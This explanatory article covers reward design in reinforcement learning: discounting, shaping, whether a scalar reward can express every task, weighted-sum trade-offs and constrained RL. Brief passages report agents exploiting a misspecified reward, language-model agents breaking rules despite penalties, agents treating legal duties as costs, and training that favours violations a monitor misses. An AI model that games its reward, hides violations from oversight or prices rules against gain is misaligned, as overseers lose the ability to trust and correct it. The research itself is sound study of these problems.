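# Why reward functions for long, many-sided tasks are hard to write by hand, and why equivalent rewards can train very different agents

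## What is a reward function, and what does it have to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the agent a number for each step, instead of showing it the right action. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximize the total of these numbers. The method's successes include games such as Go, chess and poker, as well as data-centre cooling and language-model fine-tuning, according to Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*.

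Reward functions are appealing partly because a designer can pose a problem without knowing how to solve it. Roy (2024) points out in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer only needs to be able to rate solutions. For example, a weak Go player can tell who won, and so can write a reward function for a program that goes on to beat every human. However, the designer controls the agent's behaviour only indirectly, through the rewards.

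### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state and chooses an action, and the environment moves to a next state, possibly with some randomness. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward function then assigns a number to the combination of state, action and next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and an episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

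In a simple example, an agent moves left or right along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in cell 0, where moving left leaves it in place. The reward is 1 for entering cell 4, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other step. The states are the cells, and a policy gives either a move or a probability of each move for each cell from 0 to 3.

What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay:

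G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

In the corridor γ is 0.9. An agent that walks straight to the end collects 0, 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that steps back once on the way needs six moves and gets 0.9⁵, about 0.59. The reward function doesn't mention speed, so the shorter walk is better only because of the discount factor. With γ = 1, every walk that reaches the end would have a return of 1. Choosing γ is therefore part of specifying the task, though designers often treat it as a technical setting. It also sets roughly how far ahead the agent looks. Roy gives the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ), which is about 10 steps for a γ of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

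A value function gives the expected return from each state for an agent that follows a particular policy. If the agent tosses a coin at every step, cell 0 has a value of about 0.27. If it always moves right, cell 0 has a value of 0.729, which is the highest value any policy achieves there. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return under the reward function, and the only optimal policy in the corridor is to move right in every cell. The table gives the return from each cell if the agent moves right or left once and then moves optimally. Since moving right is optimal, the middle column also gives the optimal value of each cell.

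| Cell | Move right, then act optimally | Move left, then act optimally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 |

Each cell's optimal value is 0.9 times the next cell's, except before the last move, when it equals the reward itself. This is an example of the Bellman equation, in which each available action is valued at its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state, and the state's optimal value is the largest of these. Someone who knew the whole environment could solve these equations directly, but a learning agent does not know it and has to work from experience.

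### How a learner uses the reward

Value-based methods estimate the numbers in the table and then pick the action with the highest estimate. The best-known of them, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate a fraction of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the largest estimate in the next state. If every estimate in the corridor starts at zero, nothing changes until the agent first enters cell 4, because every reward and estimate until then is zero. That step raises the estimate for moving right from cell 3. The next time the agent moves from cell 2 to cell 3, part of the increase passes back to cell 2, then on later moves to cell 1 and finally to cell 0. The reward therefore affects the estimate at the start of the corridor only through the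 estimates for the cells in between. In large problems a neural network replaces the table.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. In the corridor, the policy's parameters could be four numbers that set the probability of moving right in each cell. In practice, they are often the millions of weights in a neural network. The agent plays out some episodes, and the algorithm shifts the parameters to make each action more likely, in proportion to the return that followed it. After a straight walk down the corridor, the returns for the four moves right are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the designer cuts episodes off after ten steps and the agent has not reached cell 4 by then, all the returns are zero, and this plain form of the method leaves the parameters unchanged. Most working versions subtract a baseline, such as the average return, so that actions with worse results than usual become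 less likely.

### Stating the task and guiding the learner

Both kinds of method learn from the reward step by step, starting when the agent still acts more or less at random. The reward function therefore has to define the task by determining which policies count as good. It also has to guide the learner, with rewards along the way that let a given algorithm find a good policy in the time available.

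Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, observes that standard practice uses a single function both to evaluate the agent and to direct its learning. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish the same two roles and call the guiding part "bread crumbs". They set that part aside to ask which tasks rewards can express, and they prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, the usual kind.

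Guidance matters only because agents have limits. An agent that could immediately work out the optimal policy would need only a correct statement of the task. Real agents have limited computing power, limited experience and imperfect models of their surroundings. Sorg's central argument is that a designer can often get better results from such an agent by giving it a reward that differs from the designer's own. In Sorg's chess example, a reward for winning and a penalty for losing match the designer's aim exactly, but the agent receives neither until the game ends. An extra reward for capturing the opponent's queen gives the agent feedback much earlier, but capturing queens is not the aim, and the agent could learn to pursue the queen even when doing so loses the game.

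The chess example depends on the difference between sparse and dense rewards. A sparse reward is zero at almost every step, often until success, while a dense reward gives a signal at most steps. The corridor's reward is sparse. Even in such a small world, an agent that moves at random takes 20 steps on average to reach cell 4 and discover the reward.

An obvious remedy is to give the agent a reward of 1 for every move right. Almost every step then provides information, and the agent quickly learns that right is better than left. But this reward also changes the task. Walking straight to cell 4 gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. If the agent instead walks to cell 3 and then moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever, it gets a reward of 1 on every second move of the loop, and its total return is about 6.16. The optimal policy under this reward therefore never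 enters cell 4. Knox uses a similar reward, 1 for each action towards the goal and 0 otherwise, as an example of a misaligned reward in a grid world.

A different dense reward avoids this problem. If every move earns −1, including the one into cell 4, the agent gets a signal at each step, and the straight walk is still the only optimal policy. The two dense rewards look about equally sensible, and a reader has to add up the returns to see that only one of them specifies the task.

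### The task metric and the training reward

The pacing agent fails despite its excellent return, so the designer needs another measure to detect the failure. This is the task metric, which measures the success the designer cares about and is distinct from the reward used in training. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a function that takes a whole trajectory, the record of states and actions in an episode, and returns a score. For the corridor, the metric could be whether the agent reached cell 4, or how many moves it needed. Some metrics translate directly into a reward for each step, but not all do.

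The test environment that Booth and colleagues use shows how a reward can differ from the task metric without anyone making a mistake. An agent moves about a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A designer could use that count as the reward, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and some algorithms learn from it. Many learn faster from a reward that also takes thirst into account.

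In earlier work on a version of this environment without a time limit, Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the best-performing reward had four levels: −0.05 when the agent is both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is only hungry, 1.0 when it is only thirsty and 0.5 when it is neither. The gap between −0.05 and −0.01 is a small reward for drinking. The metric does not count drinking, but rewarding it helps the agent learn. No one would judge the finished agent by its return on this reward, which matters only if the agent also eats often.

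Researchers disagree about how far the training reward should depart from the metric. Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. The designer first writes a reward function that states the task correctly, then adds separate terms as guidance (reward shaping) only if learning is too slow, tracking the return with and without them. Sorg is much more willing to give an agent goals that its designer does not share. Still, both keep the statement of the task separate from the guidance. Most reinforcement learning problems, as Knox notes, instead come with one reward function that is already shaped, so there is no separate record of what the designer wanted.

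### Two claims about reward design

Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022) write in *Tiered Reward* that it is generally hard to design a reward that induces the desired behaviour, even before considering which rewards make learning fast. The first difficulty is in stating the task and the second is in guiding the learner, and claims about each need separate evidence.

It is hard to write a correct reward for a long, many-sided task. The corridor example doesn't show this difficulty because its task fits in one sentence, but driving does. A designer might begin with a reward for arriving and a penalty for crashing. Sorg asks what to add next, such as penalties for speeding, driving on the shoulder, or changing lanes too often. If the designer forgets to penalize driving on the shoulder, the agent may well do it. Roy describes the general pattern, in which designers write a reward that works in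 the situations they picture, and the agent then explores its way into others. Fixing the reward is also hard because rewards accumulate over time, discounting shrinks the later ones, and every new term trades off against the existing ones.

The claim about guidance is that two rewards that state a task equally well may still train very different agents. This could be true even when nobody doubts what the task is. In the corridor, a reward of 1 at the end makes the same policy optimal as a penalty of 1 per move. Sharing an optimal policy is one sense, though not the only one, in which two rewards can state the same task. But an agent that has just started learning receives the penalty on its first move, whereas it receives the reward only once it happens to reach cell 4.

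*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the rewards that yield a given optimal behaviour as "countless", so a designer always chooses among them, knowingly or not. The difference between such rewards also appears when they are not picked by hand. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) generated rewards at random for a small grid world and kept the 5,000 under which one chosen policy was optimal. When they ran Q-learning on each, the time the agent took to learn that policy varied widely. Learning speed also depends on more than the reward, since Booth and colleagues found that a reward that works well with one algorithm or discount factor can work badly with another.

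## Can a single number per step express every task?

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that a designer can express any goal as a reward of one number per step, a scalar rather than a vector of several numbers. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected total of the scalar reward an agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as the computer scientist John McCarthy defined it, and every goal is a reward to maximize, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

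In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the related proposal that maximizing reward can account for intelligence and all its abilities. In their example, an agent earns 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to drive vehicles, persuade people to help and learn how tides move pebbles. For tasks with several aims, they wrote that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", a claim that Vamplew, Smith and colleagues quote and dispute in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). Such a reward could, for example, give a delivery robot 10 for each parcel and subtract 1 for each minute. Silver and co-authors acknowledge that researchers often treat multi-objective or risk-sensitive problems separately, but argue that solutions to special problems rarely generalize, while a solution to the general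 problem covers the special cases.

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. Bowling and colleagues treat goals as preferences about what happens, while Abel and colleagues treat them as wishes about how the agent behaves.

### Which preferences fit a reward

Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who compares histories, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent goes through. Because chance affects which history occurs, the person also compares lotteries, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. Bowling and colleagues prove that some Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, reproduces the person's preferences if and only if those preferences meet five conditions. They also provide a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean. The first four conditions come from the utility theory that John von Neumann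 and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

| Condition | What it requires | Preferences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Justice and mercy both matter, but the person cannot compare them |
| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | A over B, B over C, and C over A |
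| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better | Earn as much as possible while keeping average risk under a limit |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Safety always comes first, and speed only breaks ties |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 | Whatever the first action was, the second should be different |

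Limits on risk tend to violate the independence condition. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest earnings with an average risk of at most 1. Route A earns 5 at no risk and route B earns 10 at a risk of 2, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi drives the chosen route or stays parked, which earns nothing and carries no risk. Choosing B then earns 5 on average at an average risk of 1, which is allowed, while choosing A earns only 2.5. The company now prefers B, although the coin toss changed both options in the same way. No scoring of histories can reproduce this switch, because the coin toss halves both average scores and adds the same amount to each, which leaves their order unchanged.

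Strict priorities violate continuity. If safety always comes before speed, then a gamble between a fast safe trip and a crash is worse than a slow safe trip, however unlikely the crash. No odds make the two options equally good, so no finite penalty for crashing can express the priority.

The first four conditions are enough to give every history a utility, a number whose expected value the person wants to maximize. The designer could then reward each step with the change in utility that it causes. However, that reward might depend on everything that happened before, so computing it could take a complete memory of the past. The fifth condition removes the dependence. If t is the first step and h is the rest of the history, it gives

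u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount factor may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues need it to vary so that one theorem can cover episodic tasks, endless tasks and average rewards. The equation also shows that, under the fifth condition, a first step can weaken or erase the preference between two continuations but cannot reverse it.

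### Tasks that no Markov reward fits

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, all of which should have higher returns than any other policy. The second is more detailed and orders policies, with some excellent, some passable and some that the agent must avoid. The third orders trajectories of a fixed length, for example to ask for the goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer subgoal within twenty. A task that named only the goal would leave out how bad each failure is. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, an agent that never moves and an agent that walks into the fire both miss the goal, but most designers would consider walking into the fire worse.

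Abel and colleagues proved that all three kinds include tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main example resembles XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It uses a world with two states and two actions, where either action moves the agent to the other state. The four policies are 11, 12, 21 and 22, where 12 means choosing action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so only 12 and 21 are acceptable.

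Let the rewards for actions 1 and 2 be x₁ and x₂ in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ in the second. The agent starts in the first state and returns to it every second step. Policy 12 therefore has a return of x₁ + γy₂ + γ²x₁ + γ³y₂ + …, which equals (x₁ + γy₂)/(1 − γ²). The other returns have the same form:

| Policy | Acceptable? | Return × (1 − γ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | x₁ + γy₂ |
| 21 | Yes | x₂ + γy₁ |
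| 11 | No | x₁ + γy₁ |
| 22 | No | x₂ + γy₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to x₁ + x₂ + γ(y₁ + y₂), and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both beat the other two, whatever the rewards. If 12 and 21 are both optimal, 11 and 22 are optimal as well. A Markov reward assigns a separate value to each action in each state, but this task depends on the combination of actions across states. The same problem arises when an agent in a grid must keep moving in one direction, no matter which.

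The XOR task also breaks the fifth condition of Bowling and colleagues. After action 1 the better continuation is action 2, and after action 2 it is action 1, so the first step reverses the preference. If the state includes the agent's last action, the designer can solve the problem by giving a reward of 1 for every change of action. Many of the impossibility results likewise hold for a given description of the state and may not hold for a richer one.

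Some tasks are impossible to express only because the designer requires all acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose every policy except 22 is acceptable in the same world. Any reward that makes 11, 12 and 21 equally good makes 22 just as good. But if the acceptable policies only have to be better than 22, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 works.

Abel and colleagues measured how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, mostly with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets at each setting, and at nearly every setting some sets had no reward that fit. Failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers warn that these trends may not hold in other worlds.

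When a fitting reward exists, a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The algorithm calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, giving later visits less weight. It does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. A policy's return is the sum of its weighted visits to each state times that state's reward, so the requirement that one policy beat another becomes a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns. Standard linear programming then finds the rewards or shows that none exist. If the designer allows only a finite set of reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, and no polynomial-time method is known.

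Abel and colleagues tried the algorithm on the grid with the fire, where 35% of moves slip sideways. They chose two very cautious policies as acceptable, both of which steer at a right angle to the direction they need to go when next to the fire and rely on a slip to make progress. Q-learning quickly found one of these policies with the reward the algorithm computed. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour on average over 50 runs, so the usual reward expressed a slightly different task.

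The algorithm can also search for one reward that works in several environments. Abel and colleagues prove that such a reward may not exist, even when each environment has its own reward that expresses the task. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a correct reward, although a designer who knew the environment could.

### Several objectives, risk and what the agent could do

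The XOR task is artificial, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find similar limits in three classes of task that designers care about. They treat a task as an ordering of all policies. Training seldom finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so they argue the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training produces. Some of their negative results depend on this demanding standard.

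When each objective in a task has its own reward, the designer needs a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that one Markov reward can replace the separate ones only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose an agent acts twice, earning either a point for safety or a point for speed each time, and the designer ranks policies by the lower of the two expected totals. Always choosing safety gives totals of 2 and 0, so it scores 0, as does always choosing speed. Tossing a coin at each step gives expected totals of 1 and 1, so it scores 1. Under a weighted sum with weights w and v, the three policies are worth 2w, 2v and w + v. The last value is the average of the other two, so no weights rank the coin-tossing policy above both. A single Markov reward also cannot express strict priorities, counting how many targets a policy meets, or maximizing one reward once another has reached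 a threshold, except in degenerate cases, such as a threshold that every policy meets.

Risk is a problem even with one objective. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this with a utility function that gives less weight to each extra unit. Skalse and Abate prove that no new Markov reward can transform an agent's returns in this way when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, as it nearly always is. A new reward that keeps every conceivable trajectory in the same order can only multiply the returns by a positive number and add a constant, which doesn't change the agent's attitude to risk.

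An example from Bowling and colleagues shows why. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether its next reward is 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it. Here too, the designer can solve the problem by adding the first reward to the state.

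Skalse and Abate call their third class modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start. The agent need not go back, so its trajectory alone does not show whether it complied. In a known building, the designer could list every room with no way back and penalize entering it, but locking one door would change the list. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a fitting reward in each particular environment, but no single reward works in all environments unless the modal part makes no real difference. They think such instructions are worth having because simulators are imperfect. An agent that has learned to avoid places from which it could quickly get into danger has some margin for error in the real world.

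### The dispute over scalar reward

Vamplew and colleagues conclude from limits of this kind that agents should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective. One of their arguments is that weighted sums can miss the best compromise. Suppose one route scores 10 on safety and 0 on speed, a second scores 0 on safety and 10 on speed, and a third scores 4 on both. With any positive weights, at least one of the first two routes gets a higher total than the third, even if passengers would choose the third on every trip.

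They also argue that priorities change. An agent that sees only the total has to learn again when the weights change, whereas an agent that sees each part can prepare policies for many weightings and switch between them. Seeing the parts also lets an agent explain a decision by describing the trade-off it made. As evidence from biology, they cite animals' separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain, whose relative importance shifts with the situation. On safety, they compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

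In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton said after a talk of theirs in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". One argument for this view is that an agent has to settle on one action, so something must weigh the objectives against each other. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley largely accept this. Their agent receives a separate reward for each objective, then internally combines them into one number using a utility function that the designer supplies.

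They also accept that a scalar reward can handle a nonlinear trade-off between objectives. The designer keeps a running total for each objective, includes the totals in the state, and gives the reward once, at the end of the episode. They object that this makes the reward very sparse, and they ask why an agent that can already see the totals should not learn from them directly. This objection concerns how well the agent learns, not which tasks a scalar can express.

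A reward given at the end of each run makes the agent maximize the average utility of its runs, so it cannot always express the goal of maximizing the utility of the average run. Suppose utility is the lower of the safety and speed totals. An agent tosses a coin at the start of each run and then pursues only safety or only speed, earning a total of 2 on one and 0 on the other. Its expected totals are 1 and 1, so its average run has a utility of 1, but every actual run has a utility of 0. A passenger would care about their own run, while the manager of a large fleet might care about the average run.

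Bowling and colleagues give a more basic reply, that vector rewards can express more than scalar ones, but only by violating at least one of the five conditions. Anyone who thinks sensible goals must satisfy independence and continuity will see little value in expressing goals that do not. This reply has some force against strict priorities, since few people would accept any delay to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. It is weaker against limits on averages, because a cap on a fleet's average risk is an ordinary request, even though the taxi company's preferences violate independence.

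A commenter on the post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley asked what splitting the reward into channels adds, given that there are other ways to give an AI information about human values. Part of the answer was the practical point that one scalar accounting for every relevant factor is very hard to write, so mistakes become more likely. That may be true even when a perfect scalar reward exists for the task.

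### Seventeen ways to state an objective

Vectors are one of many alternatives. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 formats for stating an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first format can express every ordering of policies that the second can, in every finite environment. The table gives an example of a task suited to each of five formats.

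| Format | How it scores a policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Keep a factory's output high indefinitely |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a logical formula about the whole trajectory is true | Reach the exit eventually and never touch the fire |
| Reward machine | Discounted return, with a reward function that changes as events occur | Pay for opening the door only after the agent has fetched the key |
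| Regularized reinforcement learning | Discounted return, adjusted for the probabilities with which the policy picks actions | Do the job, but vary the route |
| Outer nonlinear reward | A function of the expected discounted return | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for doing better |

None of the five is best, since each can express an ordering of policies that the other four cannot. For example, a limit average does not depend on anything that happens only early on. A logical formula is either true or false, so when nothing is random it cannot put three policies in strict order. A reward machine has a memory, but a tiny change in the policy changes its score only slightly, whereas the score from a logical formula or a limit average can jump.

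Some of the 17 formats can express everything that these five can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of those is practical to optimize in general. One of them scores a policy by any function of several expected returns. It needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state to reach its full expressive power, which makes 50 even for the five-cell corridor. Subramani and colleagues, like Bowling and colleagues, also question whether there is much to gain from the most expressive formats, because when only finitely many trajectories are possible, any preference between lotteries that a score for whole trajectories cannot capture must violate independence or continuity.

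### A reward that exists and a reward that someone can write

Most of these results concern whether a suitable reward exists, which is a much weaker requirement than a designer being able to find one. For example, if the task is to make one deterministic policy optimal, a suitable reward always exists, because the designer can give 1 when the agent takes the policy's action and 0 otherwise. But to write this reward, the designer must know the right action in every state, which the weak Go player did not.

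The algorithm from Abel and colleagues has a similar limitation. It is fast, but its inputs include the exact probability of every transition and a description of the task in terms of policies or trajectories. Even the grid with the fire, where the agent acts in only nine cells and has four moves in each, has 4⁹, or 262,144, deterministic policies to sort into acceptable and unacceptable. Skalse and Abate point out that building a reward for modal tasks takes a lot of work and detailed knowledge of the environment, even though a major purpose of reinforcement learning is to let agents pursue tasks in unknown environments.

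Vamplew and colleagues make the same point about squirrels. A squirrel's behaviour may maximize a single reward for survival, but knowing this would not help an engineer write a reward that makes a robot behave like a squirrel. Driving may be similar. Given a rich enough description of the state, a Markov reward that ranks every way of driving correctly could well exist, but the engineers would still have to work out how large the penalty for driving on the shoulder should be.

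## Why is it hard to combine several objectives and constraints in one reward?

Designers usually combine objectives by measuring each one, multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding the results. This weighted sum is the most common form of scalarisation, which means turning several objectives into one number. For a delivery robot, the reward at each step might be:

reward = w₁ × metres of progress − w₂ × energy used − w₃ × collisions

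The weights act as exchange rates. If w₁ is 1 and w₃ is 50, one collision cancels 50 metres of progress. Most designers don't know how many metres a collision is worth, though they may have a firm view on how often the robot should be allowed to collide.

Real formulas can be much longer. In *Insect-inspired Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control* (2026), the reward for a controller that regulates the temperature of several zones has more than ten weighted terms, including the average temperature error, the error in the worst zone, overheating, pressure drop, heater use and abrupt commands. To make these comparable, the formula divides each temperature error by 5 degrees and the pressure drop by a reference value. These divisors act as a second set of weights. The formula squares the temperature errors, so dividing by 10 degrees instead of 5 would shrink those terms to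 a quarter. The test of success is far simpler than the reward. For 60 seconds, every zone has to stay within 2 degrees and recirculation has to stay below a set level.

A designer can immediately calculate the reward for any behaviour, but has to train the agent to find out which behaviour the weights produce. In *Stability-guided reinforcement learning control of confined side-by-side cylinder wakes* (2026), an agent learned to calm the flow behind two cylinders. With the original reward and a penalty value of 800, it explored too little and settled early on a poor policy, which nobody could have predicted from the number 800 alone. In the final test, the swirling died down slowly and the average sideways force kept growing. A revised reward worked much better.

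### What a weighted sum cannot reach

In the earlier example of three routes, no weights could select the compromise. Each route now represents a policy for a vehicle, and the table gives the policies' totals as the designer adjusts the weights, with w for speed and 1 − w for safety.

| Policy | Speed | Safety | Total at w = 0.3 | Total at w = 0.5 | Total at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
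| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cautious | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

For any w, the totals for the fast and cautious policies add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5 and the balanced policy, with 4, never wins. Moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the vehicle from one extreme to the other.

If the balanced policy scored 6 on both objectives, any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it. If it scored 5.1 on both, w would have to lie between 0.49 and 0.51. So even when suitable weights exist, a designer who tries only a few values can easily miss them.

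If a fleet manager cares only about averages, missing the balanced policy may not be a mistake. A vehicle that tossed a coin before each trip to choose between fast and cautious would average 5 on both objectives, which beats the balanced policy's 4 and 4, though every trip would score 0 on one objective. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, treat the average over many trips and the result of each trip as different optimization criteria, and the designer has to choose between them.

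A designer who cares about each trip can use a nonlinear formula. For example, adding the square roots of the two scores gives the balanced policy 4 and each extreme policy about 3.2. But, as before, the agent may need a running total of what it has earned. In an example from Vamplew and Foale, an agent first receives 4 points on one of two objectives at random, then chooses which objective gets another 4. Its utility is the lower of the two totals. If the agent knows which objective received the first reward, it can always choose the other and get a utility of 4. Otherwise, it chooses wrongly half the time and gets 0, so it averages 2.

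The agent therefore needs its rewards even after training. These are easy to provide in a video game, but engineers often measure a robot's rewards with motion-capture systems or thermal cameras that they would rather not use outside the laboratory. Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards instead. However, the model can only predict the average of a random reward, which in this example is 2 points on each objective, so the agent still would not know which objective it was short on. If another option guaranteed 3 points on each, the agent should take that one. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the predicted rewards during training as well, so that the agent learns a policy suited to the information it will have afterward.

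### Searching for weights

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tested how hard it is to find good weights by trial and error. Their tasks resemble the control of a video game character, and the two lead researchers did the work as interns at the games company Ubisoft. The agent had to reach a green tile in an arena. It earned 1 for getting there, plus a small shaping reward for moving closer. There were up to three further requirements:

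- look at a marker 90% of the time
- stay out of lava 99% of the time
- avoid running out of energy 99% of the time

The reward function subtracted a requirement's weight at every step where the agent broke that requirement. The researchers tried every combination of seven values for each weight, ranging from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained each agent for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

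| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many of those with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker requirement was easy to meet because an agent can look at the marker while walking to the tile. The agent met it at all seven weights, and only the largest weights disrupted its navigation. Avoiding lava interferes with the route much more. The agent ignored this requirement when a weight was too low and neglected the tile when it was too high. The two pairs of weights that worked were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1. The ratio between the weights is 20 in the first pair and 4 in the second, so there is no obvious rule for getting from one solution to the other.

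The number of runs in such a search grows exponentially with the number of requirements. With seven values each, five requirements would take 16,807 runs. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a cleverer search would help somewhat. Their grid was also coarse, and with one run per combination, some good weights may have failed by bad luck, so the 343 failures don't prove that no weights work. Still, the search took more than a billion training steps, even though a person can describe the task in two sentences.

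### A penalty is a price

One difficulty is that the designer may want the agent to spend at most 1% of its time in lava, but a penalty only sets how much reward the agent loses for each step there. Suppose each step in lava subtracts 0.2 from the return and a shortcut across the lava takes two steps. An optimal agent takes the shortcut whenever it adds more than 0.4 to the rest of the return, so its time in lava depends on how many such shortcuts there are. The 1% limit isn't part of the reward, and on a map with longer detours the same penalty would lead to more time in lava.

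The designer could make the penalty large enough that breaking the rule never increases the total reward. In the vehicle example, suppose the reward is the speed score minus a penalty for any trip that scores below 4 on safety. The fast policy scores 6 points higher on speed than the balanced one, so any penalty above 6 makes the balanced policy the best. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) analyses a single choice between permitted and forbidden actions, and gives the penalty needed when the possible gains have an upper bound. If the gains can grow without limit, no fixed penalty guarantees a permitted choice. A designer therefore has to know the most an agent could gain by breaking the rule, including in ways the designer has not thought of.

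Very large penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing, which *RLVP* (2026) calls the "inaction trap". If the agent almost never completes its task, the penalties may be its only useful signal, and doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid them. The paper recommends penalizing specific bad actions, never a mere lack of progress, and keeping the outcome reward as the main signal.

Developers of AI agents use penalties in the same way. For instance, Microsoft's *RL Training Governance with Violation Penalties*, a design record for agent-training software, subtracts a penalty from the reward for each policy violation. Larger penalties don't always help here either. *TAP* (2026) reports a test on language-model agents in which most episodes in risky settings still ended in a violation after the researchers multiplied the penalties by 4 or 8. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected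 Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when only violations detected by a monitor are penalised, training can favour violations that escape detection.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that when a language-model agent's instructions state the penalty for breaking a law, the agent can come to treat a legal duty as a cost-benefit calculation. The experiment involved no training, so it is only loosely related to reward design.

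### Stating limits as limits

The main alternative is constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximizes one reward subject to limits on separately measured costs. Its mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds cost functions to the usual states, actions and rewards. Each cost has a threshold d. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π, and Cₖ(π) is its expected total of cost k, the problem is:

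maximize J(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every cost k

A policy that respects all the limits is called feasible. Feasible policies are compared only on the main reward, so an agent that is already safe enough gains nothing by becoming slower and safer. Under a weighted sum, extra safety would still add to the total. The format also suits requests that a single Markov reward cannot express, such as the taxi company's cap on average risk.

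The best feasible policy may have to be random. Suppose the vehicle in the earlier table must average at least 5 on safety. The balanced policy is not safe enough, and the cautious one has a speed of 0. Tossing a coin to choose between the fast and cautious policies meets the limit exactly, with an average speed of 5.

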